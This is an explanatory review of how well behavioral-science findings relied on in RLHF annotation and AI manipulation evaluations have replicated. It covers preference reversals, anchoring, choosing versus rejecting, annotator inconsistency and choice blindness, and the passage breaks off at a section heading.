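# Which behavioral science findings used in AI alignment and evaluation have survived replication

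## What alignment borrows from behavioral science, and what counts as surviving replication

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. Much of it relies on human judgment. Developers pay people to compare a model's answers, then train the model towards the answers those people prefer. Other researchers put a model in conversation with participants and measure whether it changes their minds. Both practices rest on assumptions about how people form preferences and how easily a message sways them, and most of the evidence on these questions comes from psychology and behavioral economics. Since the early 2010s, researchers in these fields have been repeating earlier experiments on a large scale. Some well-known effects held up, many shrank, and some disappeared. Anyone who designs an annotation task or a manipulation test around such an effect needs to know how well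 it replicated and whether it applies to people who read and rate AI text.

In February 2019, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell called for social scientists to join the alignment field in OpenAI's announcement *AI safety needs social scientists*. They warned that people's answers to questions about their own values may be unreliable, and that different ways of asking would interact with different biases. For instance, people's judgments of how wrong an action is can vary with whether the question includes the word "morally". Language models were then too weak to hold a subtle argument about values, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people in every role, such as replacing two AI debaters with two people who argue before a human judge. Today's models have made that workaround unnecessary, but the concern about unreliable answers remains.

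### RLHF and the Bradley–Terry model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns human comparisons into a training signal in three steps. Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions and ask annotators, people paid to judge outputs, which of two answers to the same prompt is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer to a prompt a single score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes practice on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF handles what can't be checked automatically, mainly style and other preferences that are hard to put into numbers.

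The usual bridge between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden score r and sets the chance that an annotator picks answer A over answer B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, that an annotator picks A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the annotator's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. A choice of B makes the fitting procedure push the two scores closer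 together or reverse their order.

Annotators often give more information than the formula uses. Lambert describes developers collecting ratings on five- or eight-step scales, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, then reducing each rating to a choice between the two before training.

Developers can use this formula without believing that a human value is literally a number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, defends it as a local approximation to a complicated process, useful because it yields a simple quantity to minimize. But the approximation rests on three assumptions, described in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026): the annotator has a preference between the answers, the task measures that preference, and errors and disagreements average out when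 developers pool many judgments.

Behavioral science bears on each of these assumptions. A long line of work on constructed preferences, which people form while answering, addresses whether a preference exists at all. Lambert addresses whether the task measures it, citing evidence that the way options are displayed influences which one people prefer. Lambert also notes that annotators' preferences may shift as they label many examples in a row, although the training procedure treats each judgment as independent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the assumptions are reasonable where annotators share an understanding of the criterion, hold stable views and work with an interface that does not distort them. Many comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer plausibly meet those conditions, but judgments about harm, political balance or emotional support are less likely to.

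The assumption that errors average out fails in ways that more data cannot fix. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that pattern. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the known violations of the model, along with annotators who want different things. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that covers choices that depend on something the reward model cannot observe, such as the annotator's identity. If the pairs are drawn uniformly, the fitted scores rank answers by how often they win, regardless of how much anyone gains from them. Suppose six of ten annotators find A slightly better than B, a gain of 1 on some scale of benefit, while four find B much better, a gain of 10. B does more good in total, 40 against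 6, but A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. Adding a thousand annotators with the same mix of preferences would only make that ranking more certain.

Annotators' mistakes can also lean in one direction, in which case averaging their ratings does not cancel the error. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in ratings may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

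Tests of manipulation and persuasion rest on different assumptions. Counting manipulative cues, such as false urgency or appeals to guilt, assumes that these cues bypass a person's reasoning, so a model that uses more of them is more dangerous. Measuring belief before and after a conversation assumes that a shift on a rating scale reflects a lasting change that would affect behavior. Recruiting participants from an online platform assumes that they respond as ordinary users would, and replacing them with simulated users assumes that the simulation responds as people do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found across 10,101 participants that the frequency of cues did not consistently predict whether manipulation succeeded, which puts the link between cues and influence in doubt.

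### How researchers check a finding

A direct replication repeats a study with new participants or new data, following the original method as closely as possible. *Replication Markets* (2020), an account of a project in which people forecast replication results, counts a direct replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant result in the same direction, usually with a much larger sample. Two other checks reuse the original data, so they are not replications in this sense. Rerunning the original analysis tests only whether the reported numbers are right, while trying other reasonable analyses tests whether the result depended on one analyst's choices.

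In a multi-lab replication, many laboratories run the same protocol and pool their results. They preregister it, meaning they file the plan publicly before collecting data, and report the outcome whatever it is. The pooled sample gives a precise estimate, and the spread between laboratories indicates whether the effect depends on place or population, as it often does. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first "Many Labs" project, which tested sixteen effects at the same set of sites, half of the effects varied between sites by more than chance would explain.

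For a registered report, the journal peer-reviews the question and method before any data exist and commits to publishing the result if the researchers follow the plan. This removes researchers' incentive to hunt for a significant result and editors' temptation to reject an uninteresting one.

A meta-analysis combines the estimates of many existing studies, giving more weight to the precise ones. It can only include results that researchers have made available, and journals have long favored positive results, a tendency called publication bias. Suppose the true difference between two groups is 0.2 standard deviations and every study has 30 people per group. A study of that size reaches the usual threshold of significance only if it observes a difference of about 0.52. If journals publish only the significant results, every published positive study overstates the true difference by a factor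 of at least 2.5, and so does their average. Adding more studies of the same kind makes this inflated average look more precise.

Real comparisons fit this picture fairly well. Li and colleagues describe a study by Kvarven and colleagues of 15 psychology topics that had both a meta-analysis and a preregistered multi-lab replication. The meta-analytic estimate was significantly larger than the replication estimate for 12 of the 15 topics, and on average it was nearly three times as large. Three standard statistical corrections for publication bias did not meaningfully close the gap. One possible reason is that each correction estimates the severity of the bias from the same small set of studies it is meant to correct. Another is that bias explains only part of the gap, since the studies in a meta-analysis also differ from the replication in participants, materials and procedure. A large uncorrected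 average from the published literature is therefore weak evidence about the size of an effect, and a corrected one also deserves some caution.

### What an effect size means

Studies in this field report most results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group means in standard deviations. Cohen's d is easier to grasp as the probability that a randomly chosen person from the treated group scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the control group. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, that probability depends only on d.

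| Cohen's d | Chance that the treated person scores higher |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.04 | 51% |
| 0.35 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 66% |

An effect of 0.04 is too small to notice in an individual. If it is real, a large enough sample will still make it statistically significant, so significance alone is weak evidence that an effect matters. An effect this small can add up over millions of users, but it is usually negligible for the design of an annotation task.

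Infants' preference for the high, sing-song speech that adults use with babies has replicated, but at about half the strength earlier studies had suggested. Li and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 34 studies with 840 infants that put the preference at d = 0.67. A replication in 67 laboratories with 2,329 infants put it at 0.35. This lowers the chance that a randomly chosen response to sing-song speech is stronger than a randomly chosen response to ordinary speech from 68% to 60%.

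### The SCORE project

The broadest recent evidence on how often published findings replicate comes from Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), a program funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and carried out by 865 researchers. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports its replications. The team began with a random sample of 3,900 papers, stratified by journal and year, published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals of psychology, economics, business, education, political science and sociology. Of these, 1,500 were eligible for replication, but a paper could go forward only if a research group had the skills and resources to take it on. Groups started work on 198 papers and finished 164, covering 274 claims.

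Each group planned a good-faith test of the claim, using the original materials where it could get them. Before the work began, independent reviewers critiqued the plan, as did at least one original author if any agreed to, and the group then preregistered it. The process resembled a registered report. For 98 papers the groups collected new data, and for the other 66 they found existing data that the original authors had not used. The samples were large enough that the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the size first reported.

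Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated by the most common criterion, a statistically significant result with the original pattern. Another 24 had a significant result with the opposite pattern. Counting each paper once, so that papers with several claims do not dominate, the replication rate was 49.3%. For psychology alone it was 49.0%. The median correlation r, which runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The share of variation that two variables have in common is r squared, so it dropped from about 6% to 1%. For two groups of equal size, this is equivalent to d falling from roughly 0.5 to 0.2.

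Some decline was bound to occur, because the team selected only positive results and some of those will have been lucky. The rate also depends heavily on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest comes from pooling each original result with its replication and testing whether the combined effect is significant. This test is generous because it includes the original result, which was selected for being positive. The lowest comes from checking whether the original estimate falls within the replication's margin of error. A large replication has a narrow margin, so a real effect half as big as first claimed fails this test.

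That last case appears to be common. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) reanalyzed the SCORE data with methods that combine each original result with its replication and correct for bias in the original. The combined estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original, yet the methods still rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs, depending on the method. This suggests that published effects are more often exaggerated than nonexistent.

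The figure of one half doesn't apply to each finding that alignment researchers cite, because it is an average over claims that hold nearly every time and claims that never do. It also comes from papers published from 2009 to 2018, most of which nobody had tried to replicate on this scale. Several of the effects used in alignment work are decades old and have multi-lab replications of their own, and that direct evidence should outweigh an average over unrelated papers.

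A single replication may not settle whether an effect exists. Suppose an effect has a 50% chance of existing and, if it exists, a true size of r = 0.10, the median in the SCORE replications. A study with 545 participants, the median sample there, would detect a real effect of that size only about 65% of the time. If the study finds nothing, the probability that the effect exists falls to roughly 26%, which is a good reason to doubt the effect but doesn't refute it. López-Nicolás found in simulations that, at typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often provide too little information for a firm conclusion. A successful replication also doesn't prove that the original researchers explained their result correctly, since it can repeat a flaw in the original design.

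No shortcut replaces reviewing the evidence for each finding. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the program's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, and that none of three automated methods consistently predicted which claims would replicate. People did better, with success rates of 76% and 78% under two methods of collecting forecasts, so their judgment is useful even though it was wrong in more than one case in five.

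### Four verdicts, and the question of transfer

Each finding below receives one of four verdicts. Preregistered multi-lab replications carry the most weight, followed by large single replications, then meta-analyses that correct for publication bias. Meta-analyses without that correction and original studies carry the least.

| Verdict | What the evidence looks like |
|---|---|
| Survived | Large replications find the effect in the original direction, at a size near the original or large enough to support the same conclusions |
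| Survived in reduced or narrower form | The effect is reliably above zero, but much smaller than first reported or present only under particular conditions |
| Contested | Strong pieces of evidence conflict, or researchers disagree on whether the replications tested the original claim |
| Did not survive | Large replications find an effect near zero, and no evidence of similar quality points the other way |

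Infants' preference for sing-song speech would fall in the second row. Drawing the boundaries between the rows takes judgment, especially the one between a much reduced effect and one too small to matter.

A verdict covers an effect in the setting where psychologists studied it, not whether the effect transfers to AI training and evaluation. Much of the evidence on biased choice comes from people choosing between gambles, and a famous experiment on having too many options used jars of jam in a shop. Those shoppers were choosing food for themselves. An annotator is paid to compare many pairs of long answers to other people's questions, follows written guidelines about what counts as better, and is unaffected by the choice. Any of these differences could weaken or strengthen an effect. Results can vary even between settings that are much more alike. Akbulut and colleagues ran their manipulation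 test in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on public policy, finance and health, and found significant differences between countries and between topics.

The best evidence on transfer is an experiment with people judging AI text, and such experiments are scarce. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their two datasets because more widely used ones rarely have the same person rate the same output twice, which is necessary to tell a stable preference from a passing one. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released its full human preference data together with the methods behind them. For many findings, then, the case for transfer depends on how closely the original task resembles annotation. A failed replication also leaves open whether annotators show the effect. For example, they may well grow careless late in a shift even if the theory that predicted it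 is wrong, and comparing their early and late ratings would test this.

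## Preferences constructed at the moment of asking

RLHF assumes that annotators already have the preferences they report. Psychologists who study constructed preferences argue that people form a preference when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind, so a different question can produce a different preference. Political scientists add that some people answer surveys without holding any opinion on the issue. These answers, called non-attitudes, carry no information about what a person cares about, so they are less useful for training than constructed preferences, which carry some.

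### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

The best-known evidence that preferences are constructed comes from gambling experiments in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971). The experiments paired bets that were worth almost the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and a 1 in 36 chance of losing 100. The long shot offered an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25 in 36 chance of losing 150. Participants chose the bet they would rather play. Later they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price they would sell it for. A person with a settled preference should put the higher price on the bet they chose.

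Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose the safe bet from this pair all three times. The student priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and then 550. People with such preferences can lose money. At the final prices, an experimenter could sell the student the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the preferred safe bet, and buy that back for 400. The student would lose 150 points per round without playing either bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven people who had reversed their preferences. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the cycle of trades, and two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt.

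Careless answers would also produce some mismatches, so Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether error alone could explain the results. In their first experiment, with 173 students and imaginary payoffs, participants chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. In an error-only model, each person has one true ranking but sometimes misreports it, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. If p is the probability that the true ranking favors the safe bet, p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.295 to reproduce the observed frequencies, but it can never exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half. At that value of p, the two kinds of mismatch would be equally common, whatever the error rates.

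Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversals to differences in how people price bets and how they choose between them. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, and the chance of winning counts for more. Slovic later argued more generally that people often lack a complete ranking of their options and build one from the considerations that the task brings to mind.

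The effect has held up well, including with real money. In a further experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic had 14 students play the bets for cash, reminded them of their earlier answers, and invited them to reconsider. Six still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five reversed sometimes. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* then reported the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas, even for bets that lose money on average. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the effect with tighter controls and cash incentives, but it persisted.

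More recent experiments have tested when reversals occur. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, reproduced the standard pattern and found that people took longer over the choices they later contradicted, which suggests that many of these choices were between bets they found about equally attractive. Kim and Hoffman, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, let participants watch the bets being played before deciding, which made the usual reversals less common, though still more common than the opposite kind. López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024), in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, varied how easily people could recall the other bet while pricing one, and the reversal rate did not change as predicted. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the effect has survived replication.

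In annotation, the analogous change of format is from asking which of two answers is better to asking for a score for each answer alone. A bet's prize is in the same unit as the price people put on the bet, but AI answers have no obvious equivalent, so how large any reversal would be is unknown. Developers could measure it by having the same annotators do both tasks. Using an AI judge instead would not avoid the problem, since *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports the same mismatch in language models.

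### Arbitrary anchors and unstable opinions

In a related study published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students to write down the last two digits of their social security number and say whether they would pay that many dollars for goods such as a keyboard or a bottle of wine. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with above-median numbers gave values 57% to 107% higher than the rest, but nearly everyone priced the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues called this coherent arbitrariness, because an irrelevant number set the overall level while the relative values stayed sensible.

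Anchored valuation is contested, and the size of the effect has not held up consistently. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012 and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. If the effect applies to annotation, it should distort scores more than comparisons. An annotator's first few ratings might set an arbitrary level for the rest of a session, but comparisons rely only on relative judgments, which stayed stable in the original study.

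In a 1964 work on political opinion, Philip Converse examined the answers of Americans who had responded to the same policy questions several times between 1956 and 1960. On several issues, people's earlier answers poorly predicted their later ones. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and answered more or less at random, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

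Later researchers confirmed the instability but disputed the explanation. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions would produce the same pattern among people with steady views. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same issue, and the averages were much more stable than single answers. Averaging would have helped far less if most people had been guessing. The finding therefore survived in a narrower form. Single answers to unfamiliar questions are often unstable, but that does not show that the person has no view. Likewise, an annotator who gives inconsistent answers to one borderline prompt may still have a steady view that shows up when their answers to fifty such prompts are averaged.

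### Choosing versus rejecting

Some demonstrations that preferences are constructed have held up less well than the preference reversal. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir compared people who chose one of two options with people who rejected one. Logically these are the same decision, so the percentage choosing an option and the percentage rejecting it should add up to 100. One option, which Shafir called enriched, had strong advantages and strong drawbacks. The other, which he called impoverished, was average in every respect.

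The most famous problem concerned a custody dispute. One parent had average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a stable social life. The other, "enriched" parent had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also traveled a lot for work and had minor health problems. In Shafir's study, 64% of people asked to award custody chose the enriched parent, and 55% of those asked to deny custody also chose that parent. These shares total 119%, but would total 100% if the wording of the question made no difference. Shafir argued that people look for advantages when choosing and drawbacks when rejecting, and the enriched parent has more of both.

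Two large replications failed to find this. The multi-lab Many Labs 2 project presented the custody problem to thousands of people in several countries. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, describes the result as small and in the opposite direction. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, then gave all eight of Shafir's original problems to 1,026 online participants in a preregistered study, and varied the order of the options. The overall effect was d = −0.01 (confidence interval −0.06 to 0.03), compared with 0.32 in the original. The enriched parent's total was 101.8%.

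The effect was roughly zero on average, but it differed between problems. Two problems showed effects similar to the original, two showed effects in the opposite direction, and four showed none. In one of the problems that matched the original, 85% chose the enriched lottery and 33% rejected it, for a total of 119%. In an election problem, only 9% voted for the enriched candidate and 71% voted against, for a total of 80%. Chandrashekar and colleagues found support for an older theory by Douglas Wedell, which holds that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give more weight to differences between options when choosing. On this account, an attractive enriched option does better when people choose than when they reject, and an unattractive one does worse.

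Shafir disputed that the replications had tested the original claim. In *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, Shafir and Cheek (2024) argued that the custody problem depends on how people see each attribute, and that these views had changed. In new surveys, people rated the supposedly neutral parent quite positively. Shafir and Cheek used the current ratings to write two updated versions and tested each in a preregistered study with more than 550 people. The enriched parent's totals were 128% and 119%. Shafir and Cheek agreed that the original wording no longer produces the effect, which they had also failed to reproduce in 2021.

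Chandrashekar and Feldman (2025) replied in *On the process and value of direct close replications* that Shafir and Cheek had updated only one of the eight problems. The 1993 paper contained no ratings of the attributes, so nobody can check whether opinions had changed since then. Shafir and Cheek also had not preregistered their rule for deciding which attributes counted as neutral. Chandrashekar and Feldman argued that a theory becomes hard to refute if any failure can be blamed on outdated materials. Their own group had replicated many decision-making studies of a similar age with the original wording almost unchanged.

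The new custody results are good evidence that the effect can occur, but researchers have to tune the options to produce it. Whether the finding has replicated is contested because the two sides disagree about what counts as a fair test. An annotation designer who switches from "pick the better answer" to "pick the worse answer" has no sound basis for predicting which answers the change will favor.

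### The same annotators judging the same AI text

The direct way to test whether annotators' preferences are stable is to show them the same AI outputs again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten participants compared pairs of responses, as in RLHF, and compared them again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, that figure could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction. Agreement was 73.9% when participants had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers then dropped the slight preferences from their tests of reward models.

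Ghafouri and colleagues searched for similar evidence in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people held conversations with language models and scored the replies. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts on the 0-to-100 harm scale. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar two texts were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. They set the similarity cutoff at 0.90 for PRISM and at 0.70 for PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. A pair counted as inconsistent if the same annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

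| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% |

Some annotators gave very different scores to identical or similar items. One PRISM annotator saw the greeting "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests that differed mainly in technical wording. Both asked for help running a nuclear reactor dangerously hard while defeating its safety systems.

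The overall rates are less secure than these examples. For PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical replies. A person can reasonably score two different replies to the same prompt differently. Of the 65, 44 also came from the same model. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are chosen. In a robustness check using a much wider pool of PRISM pairs at the same cutoff, Ghafouri and colleagues found 54.9% inconsistent.

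The PluriHarms inconsistency rate of 35.7% comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by most of the 100 annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be equivalent. In the other four, they expected annotators to rate one prompt as more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. Annotators did so by more than 15 points in 106 cases, and the rate counts all of these as inconsistent. Treating them as sensible answers would lower it to about 20%.

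Even the supposedly equivalent pairs may not be equivalent. Li and colleagues asked a language model for eleven versions of each request, graded from benign to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. Two similar prompts may therefore be versions that the researchers meant to differ in harm. The reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so annotators as a group saw one as worse. The averages for a pair about reverse-engineering an app were 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of annotators gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart. The app pair is better evidence of unstable individual judgment, because the wording had almost no effect on the average.

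Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 repeated PRISM cases by hand. They called 25 of them non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement errors and one a real but unsettled view. They labeled all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and other generic text as non-attitudes, and they offer this as evidence that the categories are meaningful. But they assigned that label partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the text, so the result follows largely from their definition. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. They also looked only at inconsistent ratings, so the figures don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all answers.

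Inattention could account for many of the same cases. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer clear items reliably, and that they vary with content and wording. But passing a check shows only that a person was paying attention at that moment. Of the 44 cases, 26 involved generic or factual text, including an accurate explanation of geocaching rules that the same person scored 89 and 15. Careful readers should find these items easy, so lapses of attention explain the inconsistent scores at least as well as a missing preference does. The greeting scores may also have depended on the other models' replies, since PRISM participants often rated several side by side.

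The claim about flipped harm labels needs a similar correction. It relies on a separate measure of inconsistency: how much an annotator's ratings vary within a theme such as privacy, relative to that person's ratings in general. This measure compares ratings of different prompts rather than repeated ratings of the same prompt, so someone who correctly separates mild from serious privacy risks can look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues drew groups of five annotators and took a majority vote on each prompt. Using only the more consistent half of annotators flipped 17 of the 150 labels, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half flipped 11. Together that is 28, or 18.7%, which is probably the source of the reported 18.6%. Removing half the annotators at random would also flip some labels, and any filtering method has to beat that baseline.

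### Whether a better noise model is enough

Developers can reasonably reply that the Bradley–Terry model already allows for inconsistent choices, and that they can extend it with a reliability parameter for each annotator or an adjustment for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree. If an annotator would pick A over B in 75% of contexts, they consider that a weak preference and defensible to train on. But they object that the same 75% can also come from someone with no preference, or from a feature of the task that the reward model should not learn.

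Suppose an annotator has no preference between A and B but picks whichever answer is on the left 75% of the time. If A is always on the left, A wins 75% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry score gap is the logarithm of the odds, so the fitted gap is

rA − rB = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

The reward model has learned to score A clearly higher, though nobody prefers it. If the interface instead puts A on the left half the time, A wins 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 50% of the comparisons, and the reward gap is ln 1 = 0.

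A richer model could include a bonus b for the left-hand answer. If A is always on the left, the choices determine only the sum of rA − rB and b, which is 1.10. A preference of 1.10 with no bonus fits exactly as well as a bonus of 1.10 with no preference. Once positions vary, the developer can estimate both and find that the whole effect comes from position. The noise model can account for such an effect only if whoever collected the data varied the feature that caused it.

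Randomizing positions still leaves two difficulties. First, annotators with no preference dilute the preferences of the rest. If half of the annotators have no preference and the other half pick A 90% of the time, A wins 70% overall, and the fitted gap is 0.85, compared with 2.20 among the people who have a preference. The ranking is right, but the gap understates how strongly those people prefer A. Second, some features belong to the answer itself. A long answer is just as long in either position, so shuffling cannot show whether annotators pick it for its length. Even a developer who measures the effect of length must decide whether to treat it as a bias or as something people want.

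Repeating questions helps, but a single repeat can't distinguish noisy preferences from missing ones. Suppose annotators have a real preference on every pair, but ordinary noise means they pick their favorite answer only 80% of the time. Two answers will then agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, the same rate as in the three-day retest. But 68% would also result if annotators had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and non-attitudes on the other 64%, where they flipped a coin. A third round would not distinguish these explanations, since both predict three matching answers in 52% of cases. With four rounds the predictions are 41% and 44%, a difference that only a large study could detect.

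Developers can still catch erratic annotators cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. At 50 cents a judgment, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting these annotators would improve the reward model.

### What construction implies for the goal of alignment

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the problem goes beyond measurement, because a preference only ranks options and leaves out the reasons for the ranking. In their model, people evaluate options using concepts such as honesty or helpfulness, weigh these against one another where they can, and then decide. The weights depend on context, and some values cannot be compared at all. A record of past choices is therefore a poor guide to what a person would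 endorse in a new situation.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning from preferences for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. They reject preferences as the target for a general-purpose assistant, which they argue should instead follow standards suited to its social role. The people it affects would negotiate and agree on those standards.

Preference reversals show that a person's ranking of options can depend on how they are asked, which is a good reason not to treat any single set of choices as that person's values. Reversals do not show that people lack stable values, and the averaged survey answers suggest that many people have them. Replacing preferences with agreed standards would not avoid the measurement problem, because developers would still have to ask people which standards they endorse, and the answers could also depend on how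 the question is asked. Deliberation may make these answers more stable, but researchers would need to test that by asking again.

The general claim that people construct their preferences when asked has survived in a narrower form. It is well supported for close decisions where the response format changes, but there is much less support for the claim that annotators have no preferences to measure. The evidence justifies randomizing the position of answers, repeating some items, and checking whether scores and comparisons rank outputs the same way, but not discarding an annotator's judgments as non-attitudes because two of them conflict.

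## Choice blindness, or failing to notice that one's choice was swapped

In a choice blindness experiment, the researcher secretly swaps the option a person chose for the one they rejected, then asks them to explain the choice. Many people raise no objection and give reasons for preferring the option they had rejected. A recent experiment found the same with people comparing AI answers, and its author treats this as evidence against the preferences that RLHF relies on.

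### The swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. The experimenter held up two cards, and the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the cards face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some trials the participant picked it up and explained the choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other face.

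The analysis covered 354 swaps, and participants noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. Including swaps they reported noticing in later interviews raised the total to at most 26%. People who could look for as long as they liked noticed more swaps than those who had two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Among participants who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a swap.

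Independent raters judged people's explanations of swapped choices to be as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations of real ones. Some participants cited a feature that only the swapped-in face had. Others described the face they had originally picked, for instance praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most participants would have caught the swaps immediately if asked to look for them.

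### Moral and political views

Choice blindness has been found for moral opinions as well as judgments of faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. A glued slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements while leaving the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to agree that it should be permitted. Participants spontaneously noticed 34% of the reversals of general principles and 49% of those on current issues, and 69% of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. They noticed more reversals when they held stronger views, but still missed 31% of those where they had given the most extreme rating possible.

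*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the same laboratory's use of the method during Sweden's 2010 election. The researchers altered people's answers to a policy survey so that their total score favored the coalition they opposed. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they were asked to explain, and 92% of participants accepted a total that contradicted their original position. The researchers concluded that 48% were willing to consider switching coalitions. That figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after the experiment, while 10% moved from firmly supporting one side to firmly supporting the other.

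Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) independently repeated the political experiment before Argentina's 2015 election. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, they found that people detected 40% of 131 altered answers face to face and 45% of 4,848 online. None of the 56 people interviewed in person switched candidates. Online, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group whose answers were unaltered, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It is therefore unclear whether a swap can change votes, although many people in both countries did not detect altered answers.

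### How many people notice depends on how researchers ask

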